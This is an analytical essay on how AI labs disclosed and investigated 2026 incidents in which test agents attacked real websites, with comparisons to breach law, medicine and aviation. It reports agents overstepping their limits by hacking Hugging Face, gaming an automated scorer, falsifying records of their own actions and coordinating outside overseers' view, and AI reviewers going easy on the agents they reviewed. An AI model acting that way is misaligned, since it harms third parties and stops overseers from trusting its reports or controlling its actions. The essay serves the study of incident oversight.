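The next disclosures came through a supplier. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers, had built the tests in which all three incidents began. Anthropic alerted it on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website during Irregular's tests, and OpenAI (2026) made this public on 4 August. Meta then disclosed a similar incident, also in one of Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the incidents in these later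 disclosures to the same underlying issue.

ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says OpenAI's incident prompted the admissions by Anthropic and Meta. That is clearly right for Anthropic, but Meta's discovery may have come more from the contractor it shared with Anthropic, which heard about the problem only because Anthropic had gone looking.

Meta said far less than the other two. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August, while *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) says the news site The Information broke the story on 6 August. A Meta spokesperson told Osmonbekov that the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". The comparison was fair, but it made the failure look like the industry's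 problem rather than Meta's. The spokesperson promised a "full retrospective" once Meta had all the facts. That retrospective should answer a question the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked in a letter, about how Meta decides to let a model run with reduced safeguards.

Public warnings don't always change what others do in time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, started a routine test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's first post. Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits the Institute intended. Its staff identified the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour of the first alert. They did find their problem within days, whereas Anthropic had taken months.

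Anthropic took only part of the lesson at first. Its July post listed several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and judged its own to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that surrounds a model in a test). Some of the differences were real, but the list resembles what Cook and Woods called distancing, and the most important difference no longer held after Anthropic's next account. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, added two faults in the models themselves: they had interpreted evidence in ways that suited what they were already doing, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

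In its correction of 9 September, which Infosecurity Magazine reported, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It also conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because it had relied on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Anthropic said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Publishing early and correcting later was better than saying nothing until September, but the July post could have left open the question of the models' reasoning.

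There is some good evidence that Anthropic learned from OpenAI's account. Its researchers used OpenAI's published details to build simulations of the Hugging Face incident, then ran their own models through them. They also found weaknesses in Anthropic's own practices. In the spring, the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it wrote in August that this effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". There was also a small-scale form of early closure, in which reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

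### Counting repeats

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, involving several companies' models, in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases. Such counts can rise even while a company improves, so a rise after a postmortem does not necessarily mean that the postmortem failed.

Better detection is one reason a later disclosure may not mean a new failure. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, before the other three, but the company found it only after looking again. It then widened its search from about 141,000 records to 481 million. A chart of disclosures by date would make the incident look like a new failure in September, about six weeks after the July post. The same chart would show no failures for a company that never searched.

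Growing use has a similar effect. The three July incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic made such failures ten times rarer but ran twenty times as many tests, it would have twelve bad runs instead of six.

The systems also change quickly. Anthropic released Opus 4.6, one of the models in its April 2026 account, five months after its 2025 postmortem, so the earlier fixes were for a service that had since changed a good deal. Whether the second failure was a repeat depends on how broadly one describes the first. Anthropic did not report sending requests to the wrong servers again, but it again took weeks to notice that its answers were getting worse. A company could prevent this argument by stating in the postmortem what would count as a repeat. OpenAI, for example, could have defined a repeat as any later update that it had to withdraw for flattering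 users.

Replaying a failure gives a better measure than waiting for another one. Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents as tests. In one test, Mythos 5, a model involved in the incidents, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of trials, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Unlike incident counts, these rates do not depend on how many customers the company has or how hard it searches its records. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better, or just differently, in the real world. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training explain the improvement, but it found no single root cause for the original behaviour.

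## Does the fear of lawsuits keep causes from being written down?

Fear of lawsuits often keeps the causes of data breaches from being written down. Lawyers who handle breaches have told researchers that they regularly instruct investigators not to write a final report, because people suing the company might obtain it. Nobody seems to have studied AI companies in the same way, but in the United States they face the same rules of evidence and a growing number of lawsuits. Medicine and aviation have found ways to make it safer to be candid, though some kinds of protection could deprive victims of evidence.

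### How an analysis becomes evidence

Suppose an engineer at the dental software company writes in a postmortem: "We knew for eight months that the agent could delete live data. Managers rejected a confirmation step." Other engineers need to read this. The clinic's lawyer would also want to read it, because it shows that the company knew of the danger and had a safer design available.

In an American lawsuit, the clinic could get the postmortem through discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents the other requests, including emails and drafts. The clinic could then use the postmortem as an admission, because courts generally let one side use the other's statements against it, including what employees write about their work. Even an engineer's hasty guess about the cause could be used this way, and the company would have to explain it away.

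Shareholders might also sue if the company were publicly listed. In a securities fraud case, they usually have to show that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly. It would help them if an internal report in March had described the agent's permissions as dangerous and the chief executive had then praised the agent's safety in April. Listed companies almost never mention particular AI failures in their filings, so a frank internal report could make those filings look misleading.

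Two legal protections can keep documents out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with a consultant whose help the lawyer needs. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so the clinic could still ask when the managers rejected the proposal. A postmortem that engineers write to repair the product is mainly a business document, and copying in a lawyer does not make it privileged.

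Publishing an account carries a similar risk. The states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cited its own admissions about the Hugging Face incident. But OpenAI was already facing the Raine family's suit and others when it published its long report, so legal risk does not always stop a company from publishing an account.

### Complaints and bug reports

McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, thinks the risk of lawsuits helps explain why companies share so little. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues that companies are often best placed to explain AI failures but avoid recording "harm", because plaintiffs have to prove harm. Many instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes about flaws in a model.

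McGregor points to several lawsuits. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar suits awaited the outcome. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. The verdict against Meta and Google matters to AI companies because it suggests that courts may treat software as a product that can be defective. Because a settlement sets no precedent, the law on chatbots is still unclear, which probably makes company lawyers more cautious.

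Incident analogues are useful but leave out a lot. A bug report on the dental agent might say "bulk delete ignores record status" without mentioning that a clinic lost 6,000 patients' records. An engineer could fix the fault from this description but might not realise it was more urgent than a misplaced button. The bug report would also be open to discovery, so avoiding the word "harm" gives the company less protection than it might expect.

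McGregor gives no figures for how often companies avoid such records. Legal risk is one possible reason, but companies may also want to avoid embarrassment or protect trade secrets.

### What breach lawyers leave unwritten

The closest direct evidence comes from research on data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports 69 interviews from 2020 to 2022 with people who deal with breaches, including forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and 23 lawyers.

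Many of the lawyers had changed their practice because of a case against the bank Capital One. In 2019 a thief took the personal data of 100 million of its customers. The bank hired a law firm the day after it discovered the breach, and the security company Mandiant investigated under the firm's direction. Mandiant's report explained where the bank's defences had failed and what to repair. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been much different without a lawsuit. The bank had also weakened its case by sharing the report with technical and management staff, the people best able to use it.

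Some lawyers concluded that it was safest to have no written report. All 23 lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they did not always encourage a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

| What lawyers kept out of writing | Their reason | What it cost |
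|---|---|---|
| The final report, especially if the findings were bad | Plaintiffs cannot obtain a report that nobody wrote | Staff had nothing to consult later, and the worst failures left the thinnest records |
| Recommendations | A client that followed three out of nine might look negligent after another breach | Technical staff had no outside advice to support a request for money |
| Plain descriptions of weaknesses | Plaintiffs could quote them as proof of fault | One investigator spent two or three days arguing over whether to call a server vulnerable |
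| Documents for insurers | Sharing them might end the privilege | Insurers had to rely on phone calls, which were often inaccurate or short of detail |

Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough. One investigator disagreed, saying that nobody could read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block, and that the person who heard the advice might soon leave the company. Others complained that lawyers garbled technical recommendations when passing them on.

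These interviews are good evidence of how the practice works, but not of how common it is. Schwarcz and colleagues also did not measure whether companies without a report suffered more breaches later. The investigators had a financial interest because they sell reports. Some lawyers dismissed their recommendations as standard lists meant to win more business.

The fear of lawsuits may be greater than the risk, because most breaches never lead to a suit and few suits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that law firms specialising in breaches benefit from stressing the danger. But when courts do have to decide, they usually order companies to disclose their consultants' material. Greenwald (2025), in *Partner David Greenwald Discusses Cyber Breach Response in The Circuit Rider*, counts nine such orders in twelve cases since 2015. The companies that kept their material private had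 run two separate investigations, one to advise the lawyers and one to find and repair the fault. None of the lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed did this, mainly because it cost too much.

Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* describes a similar case, in which the restaurant and hotel company McMenamins had to disclose its report on a ransomware attack. The court considered, among other things, whether the report was the only analysis of the breach. A company that writes one honest report for everybody is therefore in a weak position to withhold it. The blogger Dissent (2025), who summarised the article under the same title, lists its advice to save important updates for phone calls where possible.

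The risk of having to hand over documents in a lawsuit does not always stop people from writing them. Companies still paid for security tests and audits before any breach, although courts rarely treat the resulting reports as privileged. Lawyers sometimes toned down the results, but most of the people interviewed thought the benefits of testing easily outweighed the legal risk. Fear of lawsuits seems to be much stronger after a breach, when victims might sue and a lawyer is in charge of the investigation.

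McGregor advises AI companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. The breach investigations suggest this could be difficult, because they also put lawyers between the evidence and the engineers, often with poor results. A company's own lawyers might do better because they know the product, but the engineers would still need to learn why each requirement existed. Otherwise, someone might later remove the confirmation step because it slowed down demonstrations.

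### The limits of an apology

Between 1999 and 2015, 39 American states adopted laws that prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, according to *The Failure of "Sorry"* (McMichael, 2019). Legislators hoped the laws would encourage candour in medicine and that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue.

In *Sorry Is Never Enough* (2019), McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi used eight years of claims from a large malpractice insurer to test the effects of laws that keep doctors' apologies out of court. The laws made no substantial difference for doctors who regularly performed surgery. For other doctors, they increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. One explanation is that surgical patients already know about the risks, while other patients may first learn from the apology that their doctor made a mistake, and can then look for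 other evidence.

An earlier study by Ho and Liu was more favourable. It found that malpractice payments were 13 percent ($32,342) lower in states with apology laws, according to *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. The study used a national database of cases that ended in a payment, which left out claims that ended without one.

Most of these laws also protect only expressions of sympathy. The medical news site MDedge counts 33 states with this narrower protection and five that protect admissions of fault. Under the narrower laws, a doctor can safely say "I'm sorry you're in pain", but a patient may be able to use "I misread your scan" in court. The laws are therefore a poor test of what would happen if doctors could safely explain what went wrong. An increase in lawsuits isn't necessarily bad for patients either, because some may have sued over valid claims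 they would otherwise never have discovered.

### Hospitals that admit fault and pay

From July 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals investigated each claim. If they found an error, they admitted fault and offered compensation; if not, they explained their reasons and defended themselves. They later linked these investigations to their patient safety work, so the findings could reach people able to prevent further injuries.

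*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007. Before the programme there were an average of 38.7 lawsuits a year, and afterwards there were 17.0. Even if every case still open had become a lawsuit, the later figure would have been 22.6. New claims of all kinds fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays. The time to resolve a typical claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000.

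Candour did not ruin the hospitals, but it may not have caused all of the improvement. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of the period. The university also employed its doctors and owned the company that insured them, so it could admit fault without negotiating with an outside insurer.

It is also unclear how well patients did. The number of compensated claims fell from 53.2 to 31.7 a year, and payments to patients fell by 59 percent relative to the hospitals' revenue. These figures don't show whether the hospitals injured fewer people or some patients accepted less than a court would have given them.

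Later evidence from Massachusetts is encouraging but disputed. *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) compared four hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that did not. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal costs, and none had worse ones. *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz, 2023) says the analysis had three serious statistical flaws. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reports that experts wanted more evidence that such programmes make patients safer.

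The dental software company could copy this approach by telling the clinic about the rejected confirmation step and offering to pay for its losses. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users would find this harder because it may not know whom it has harmed. Hospitals can also use decades of malpractice cases to estimate how much to pay for an injury, while an AI company that admits fault once cannot easily predict how many other people will sue.

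### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

Aviation protects some reports made before anyone has been hurt. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on a similar approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots had reason to be wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can now write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes their names before sharing the reports.

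The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who file them, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation but will normally waive the penalty. A person qualifies for the waiver only if they filed a report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years.

This immunity takes little away from victims, because it excludes accidents and does not prevent injured passengers from suing an airline. For the same reason, it would solve only part of the problem for AI. A pilot may fear losing a licence, but an AI engineer is more likely to fear being fired, and the company fears paying damages. A regulator's promise would not remove either fear. Proposals for AI "safe harbours", which would protect companies or researchers who report problems, need to specify which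 of these risks they cover.

An AI version of NASA's system would probably work best for near misses. An engineer could report that an agent had almost deleted live records, and other companies could check their own agents without learning which company ran it. NASA's reports are voluntary, so they can show what kinds of mistakes happen but not how often, and the same would be true of an AI version.

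### What victims could lose

Stronger protection after an accident is harder to justify. If the dental clinic could not obtain the company's postmortem, it might never learn that managers had rejected a confirmation step. A company might also try to hide ordinary business documents by including them in a protected investigation.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the analysis that a company produces after a breach, but not earlier documents. Under a similar rule for AI, the clinic could not demand the postmortem, but it could still obtain the engineer's original proposal and the managers' reply. The company could share its analysis with insurers, regulators and business partners without losing the protection. In return, the company would have to preserve technical evidence, such as server logs and copies of disks, and give it to the people suing.

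They also suggest a rule that later security improvements cannot be used to prove earlier negligence. American courts already apply a similar rule to safety repairs, so the dental company should be able to add a confirmation step without the clinic using it to prove fault. But this rule may not cover a report that recommends improvements the company never makes.

Victims would still have to interpret the technical evidence, which can require expensive experts. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest software that turns the evidence into a readable report. For an AI agent, the company would also need to save the exact version of the model, its instructions and its permissions. Even a perfect copy would show only what the agent could do. To learn why the managers had allowed it to do that, the clinic would need their emails or testimony.

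Another proposal, from the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, would let a judge order disclosure if the victims had a substantial need for the material and could not get it elsewhere. This is safer for victims but less reassuring to the people writing the analysis. Many breach lawyers stopped asking for reports because they were unsure what judges would protect, and under this proposal an engineer at the dental company would still have to guess whether a judge might release the sentence about the managers.

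## What have outside investigators found that company accounts left out?

Outside investigators can describe mistakes that a company's own staff might leave out, but they depend on what the company lets them see. In August 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research published an inquiry into how OpenAI's models behaved during the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also corrected a common explanation of the agents' motive. But they could say almost nothing about the decisions of OpenAI's staff, because OpenAI had excluded that subject. Anthropic has since agreed to a broader inquiry by METR, which helped to uncover another incident before the inquiry began.

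### Three visits to OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their methods and findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company's first public post. They planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, over three visits.

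On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board that the agents had set up for themselves. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million board entries, though the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

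On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they tested how much was still missing from the transcripts. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. With complete transcripts, they would have found nearly all of these agents. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the agent responsible for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

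The researchers had offered to publish with a clear warning about the gaps, and OpenAI at first preferred that to waiting for more data. After seeing the result of the test, OpenAI invited them back on 15 August and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, selected with a simple search. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more only to an agent. They estimate that their final set of about 1,300 transcripts captures a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

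The extra transcripts changed what the researchers believed had happened. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a term in many of the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had sent hundreds of assignments to the others. They also learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, readers would have learned nothing about the falsified records and little about the agents' main organiser.

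### What the inquiry added

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Most never used the board, but about 1,200 did, and they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on OpenAI's internal prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues also looked at 533 agents already active on the board around the time the attack began. More than 90 percent of them quickly joined in. OpenAI had called the incident an "outlier scenario". The circumstances may well have been unusual, but attacking Hugging Face was typical behaviour for the agents in them.

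The inquiry's most useful correction was to accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents did so mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, and that nearly all their effort went into fooling it. Many news reports had said the attack was an attempt to steal the test answers, though OpenAI's August post had conceded that most of the agents already had their answers. The agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's set-up did not include.

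A company's remedy depends on what it believes its agents were trying to do. If it thinks they aimed to get the answers, it will guard the answers more carefully. If it knows they aimed to deceive the scorer, it has reason to ask why its training taught them to put so much weight on passing, and why it gave them tasks that nobody could pass honestly.

The evidence on motive is fairly strong, though less exact than it looks. AI reviewers examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons, and the reviewers recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 and in solutions or other agents' records for 89. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent, but the researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully.

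An agent's stated reason may also differ from its real one, as Anthropic conceded about Claude. But the inquiry had other evidence. The agents had assigned one another parts of the work of fooling the scorer and spent days on it, which is hard to explain if they mainly wanted the answers.

The researchers found that the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some questioned whether it was ethical, and one refused to take part. The researchers searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought of warning a human, but none did. More reassuringly, the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and when they wrote about falsifying records, they aimed to fool the scorer.

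### A question from OpenAI

The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed in an article the day before the agreement: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

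OpenAI had good reason to ask, but the question also served its interests, because a "yes" would shift some of the responsibility to the outside experts who had built the test, ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues answered partly yes. They cite an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs in the test are impossible to break into in the required way, and they found that impossible tasks drove agents to look widely for ways to cheat. But OpenAI had chosen the test and decided how long the agents could keep trying.

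The estimate that 30 percent of the tasks were impossible is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's count of 198 unsolved tasks out of 898, or 22 percent. If 30 percent were impossible, about 270 should have remained unsolved. The estimate may be too high, it may describe a different version of the test, or earlier models may have received credit for "solving" impossible tasks by cheating. The last explanation is worth checking because it would mean that OpenAI's scoring had been rewarding cheating for some time.

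### What the researchers could not ask

All seven questions were about the agents or their test, not OpenAI's staff. The agreement also left out three subjects from METR's article: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their behaviour had arisen in training. The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation or its planned fixes.

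Published accounts differ about the dates. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, and Forlini both give the period as 7 to 13 July. According to the report itself, OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The longer period includes the alert of 27 June and the security incident of 5 July, so the researchers could look at those days, but the questions did not allow them to examine what OpenAI's staff had decided.

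OpenAI told the researchers that it chose 26 June as the starting date because a model first gained administrator access to the shared service that day. By the company's own account, its responders did not discover this kind of access until 5 July, nine days later. If OpenAI's date is right, a model had taken control of the service the day before the alert that the on-call staff decided was no reason to stop the test. The researchers could not check whether 26 June was the first time, because that was also outside their scope.

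OpenAI therefore remains the main source for what its own staff knew and did. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists the company's missed chances to spot the agents among the details from the METR and Redwood inquiry, but they come from OpenAI's own report. The company's postmortem disclosed more about these missed chances, the subject most embarrassing to OpenAI, than the outside inquiry did.

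Outsiders later tested one of the safeguards. METR's *Updates*, a list of its posts, records that one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitors its own agents. In October they reported several new weaknesses. These do not disprove OpenAI's claim that its improved monitoring would have raised the alarm before the July breach, because a system that would catch a repeat of that breach could still miss something different. But nobody outside the company could have known about weaknesses of this kind in August.

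### Why an AI read most of the evidence

The three researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens (the fragments of words that AI models process). Three million tokens of ordinary English is about 2.25 million words, which would take a person 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. In six twelve-hour days, the three researchers together could have read one transcript of that length and less than half of another.

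The researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The AI reviewers made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

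The AI reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's software and had given it a harmless-sounding description. The reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second AI to check the review, it replied that the first might have been too harsh, since the other agents had approved the change.

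GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying to them, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. Even if it never lied, its sympathy for other agents is a concern, because a lenient reviewer can choose the more favourable of two summaries hundreds of times. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested some of its new monitoring on its own incidents. One monitor missed the most worrying case because the monitored model's written reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

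A model from another company would not have been reviewing models related to it, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to show its confidential records to a competitor's system. More time would also have helped. The researchers ran twelve searches across all the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, but they did not have time to read and use much of what three of them returned, including one about agents evading security checks. They also added some stories to the report after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer look up how those stories had ended.

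These problems affect some findings more than others. A plain text search, which needed no judgement from an AI, matched 1,196 transcripts, close to the figure of 1,200 agents. The figure of 700 depends on an AI's decisions about which agents had taken part in the attack. The AI reviewers found falsified records in 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, but they missed at least one case that the researchers knew about, so the true number is probably higher. The individual stories are the least certain, because an AI usually chose and summarised them.

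METR and Redwood took no fee, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. METR's list of updates reports that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, so METR could probably have paid for the model access itself, but it could not have bought the transcripts.

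### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The researchers state on the first page that, apart from the gaps they mark in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked gap concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the prototype, which a reader would need to know to understand why it behaved as it did. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version had more than 100, and the researchers had to paraphrase some of the others.

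OpenAI commented on several drafts, and the researchers changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI could also use the drafts when writing its own report, but the researchers did not see that report before both reports came out on 26 August. They therefore had no chance to point out that one of OpenAI's documents gave a different account of the agents' motive.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this "impacted judgment calls" while they were drafting, editing and agreeing the redactions. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing this influence, but readers cannot tell which judgement calls it affected.

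An investigation is strictly independent only if the organisation under investigation does not control its scope, staff, evidence or publication. The METR and Redwood inquiry has "independent" in its title but meets none of these conditions. Jackson and Ford's main objection is that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw", though they accept that there could be legitimate reasons for limiting the inquiry, such as the size of the task and the short time available.

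The researchers called the exercise an excellent precedent. Their view differs from the critics' mostly because the two sides are comparing the inquiry with different things. It was a big improvement on having only OpenAI's word, since the company handed over more than a thousand unedited transcripts, let nine of its researchers answer questions in some depth and twice asked the outsiders back when their data proved inadequate. But it was poor compared with an inquiry that OpenAI could not limit. Cotra seems to hold both views, having also said that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite investigators in.

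OpenAI's terms set a useful precedent by giving outside experts access to transcripts, but they also left managers' decisions out of the inquiry. Another company could now copy those terms and still announce that independent experts had examined the incident. A hurried reader would probably assume that the experts had examined the managers' decisions too.

Outside investigators can also be biased. METR and Redwood exist to study the dangers of advanced AI, and someone who already expects AI agents to misbehave may be quick to see a conspiracy in a message board. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" and perhaps the last one people will get. But the report itself reads as restrained. The researchers write that every falsified record they found was a small test and that the agents rarely tried to deceive humans. They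 also warn that the AI reviewers may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

The inquiry also gave METR a basis for informing politicians. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told a subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed AI systems doing. The incident at OpenAI was one of the main subjects of the testimony. An outside witness could tell the senators what the agents had been trying to do, but not why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue.

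### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents involving its Claude models. The agreement gives METR eight weeks, which the two can extend, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. These terms address several of the objections to the inquiry at OpenAI.

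METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines part of an internal report on the risk that Anthropic's models might act against people's wishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research. These reviews show how much the terms can vary even between the same two organisations, though neither investigates the four incidents.

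| | OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Anthropic: four incidents | Anthropic: risk report | Anthropic: speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How METR became involved | OpenAI asked METR and Redwood | Agreement with Anthropic | Agreement with Anthropic | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Scope | Seven questions about the agents and their test, for dates OpenAI set | The four incidents, with transcripts from outside their dates | One section of a report that Anthropic wrote | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
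| Evidence | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers, but not the main model | Wide access to transcripts and staff | Anthropic's report and nothing else | Confidential evidence from inside the company |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information and limited quotations | No findings on METR's list by late November | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

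The last two columns show that a report without redactions may be no more open than a redacted one. Anthropic removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but the reviewers had seen only a report that the company had already written. METR had much better access for its later assessment, but Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its best evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table describing the important evidence it had to leave out. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust that it chose the right one.

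Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a fair concern, and so is security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for publicly available AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company could reasonably ask how well an outside group will protect its secrets. Neither concern is a good reason to hide who approved a test or ignored a warning, because that information would be of little use to a competitor.

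Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November. As of late November, METR's list of publications included no findings about the four incidents, but the list is incomplete, since it also omits the report on OpenAI. METR may also have needed an extension, since OpenAI's two planned days became six.

In August, before the inquiry began, Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts for METR when they noticed a set that the company's first search, by an AI agent, had missed. One of those transcripts led them to the fourth incident. The company might have found the missing transcripts eventually, but it had already published its findings and had less reason to keep looking. At OpenAI, the outside investigators' questions about missing data similarly led the company to measure how much was missing.

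METR's inquiry could also benefit from evidence that the researchers at OpenAI lacked. OpenAI had shut down its prototype, so the researchers could read what it had done but could not run it again. Anthropic did rerun its own models from various points in the incidents, sometimes after changing the evidence the models were given.

The results would have been hard to guess from the transcripts. One of Anthropic's models had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real, but this may have been luck rather than good judgement, because it usually carried on in the company's reruns. Another model, Mythos 5, behaved much the same when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A third attacked much less often when it had clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

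The same method could have tested OpenAI's explanation. Researchers could have told the prototype exactly how the scorer worked, or allowed it to report that a task was impossible, and then counted how often it still tried to break out. If it usually stopped, that would support OpenAI's view that the impossible tasks were a large part of the problem. If it kept trying, OpenAI would have more reason to worry about its training.

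Anthropic has so far run these experiments itself and chosen which to publish, so METR might start by repeating a few. METR's access to employees could be even more useful, because it can interview the people who were there and ask whose job it was to check that the internet connection was off.

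## What would mandatory independent investigation change?

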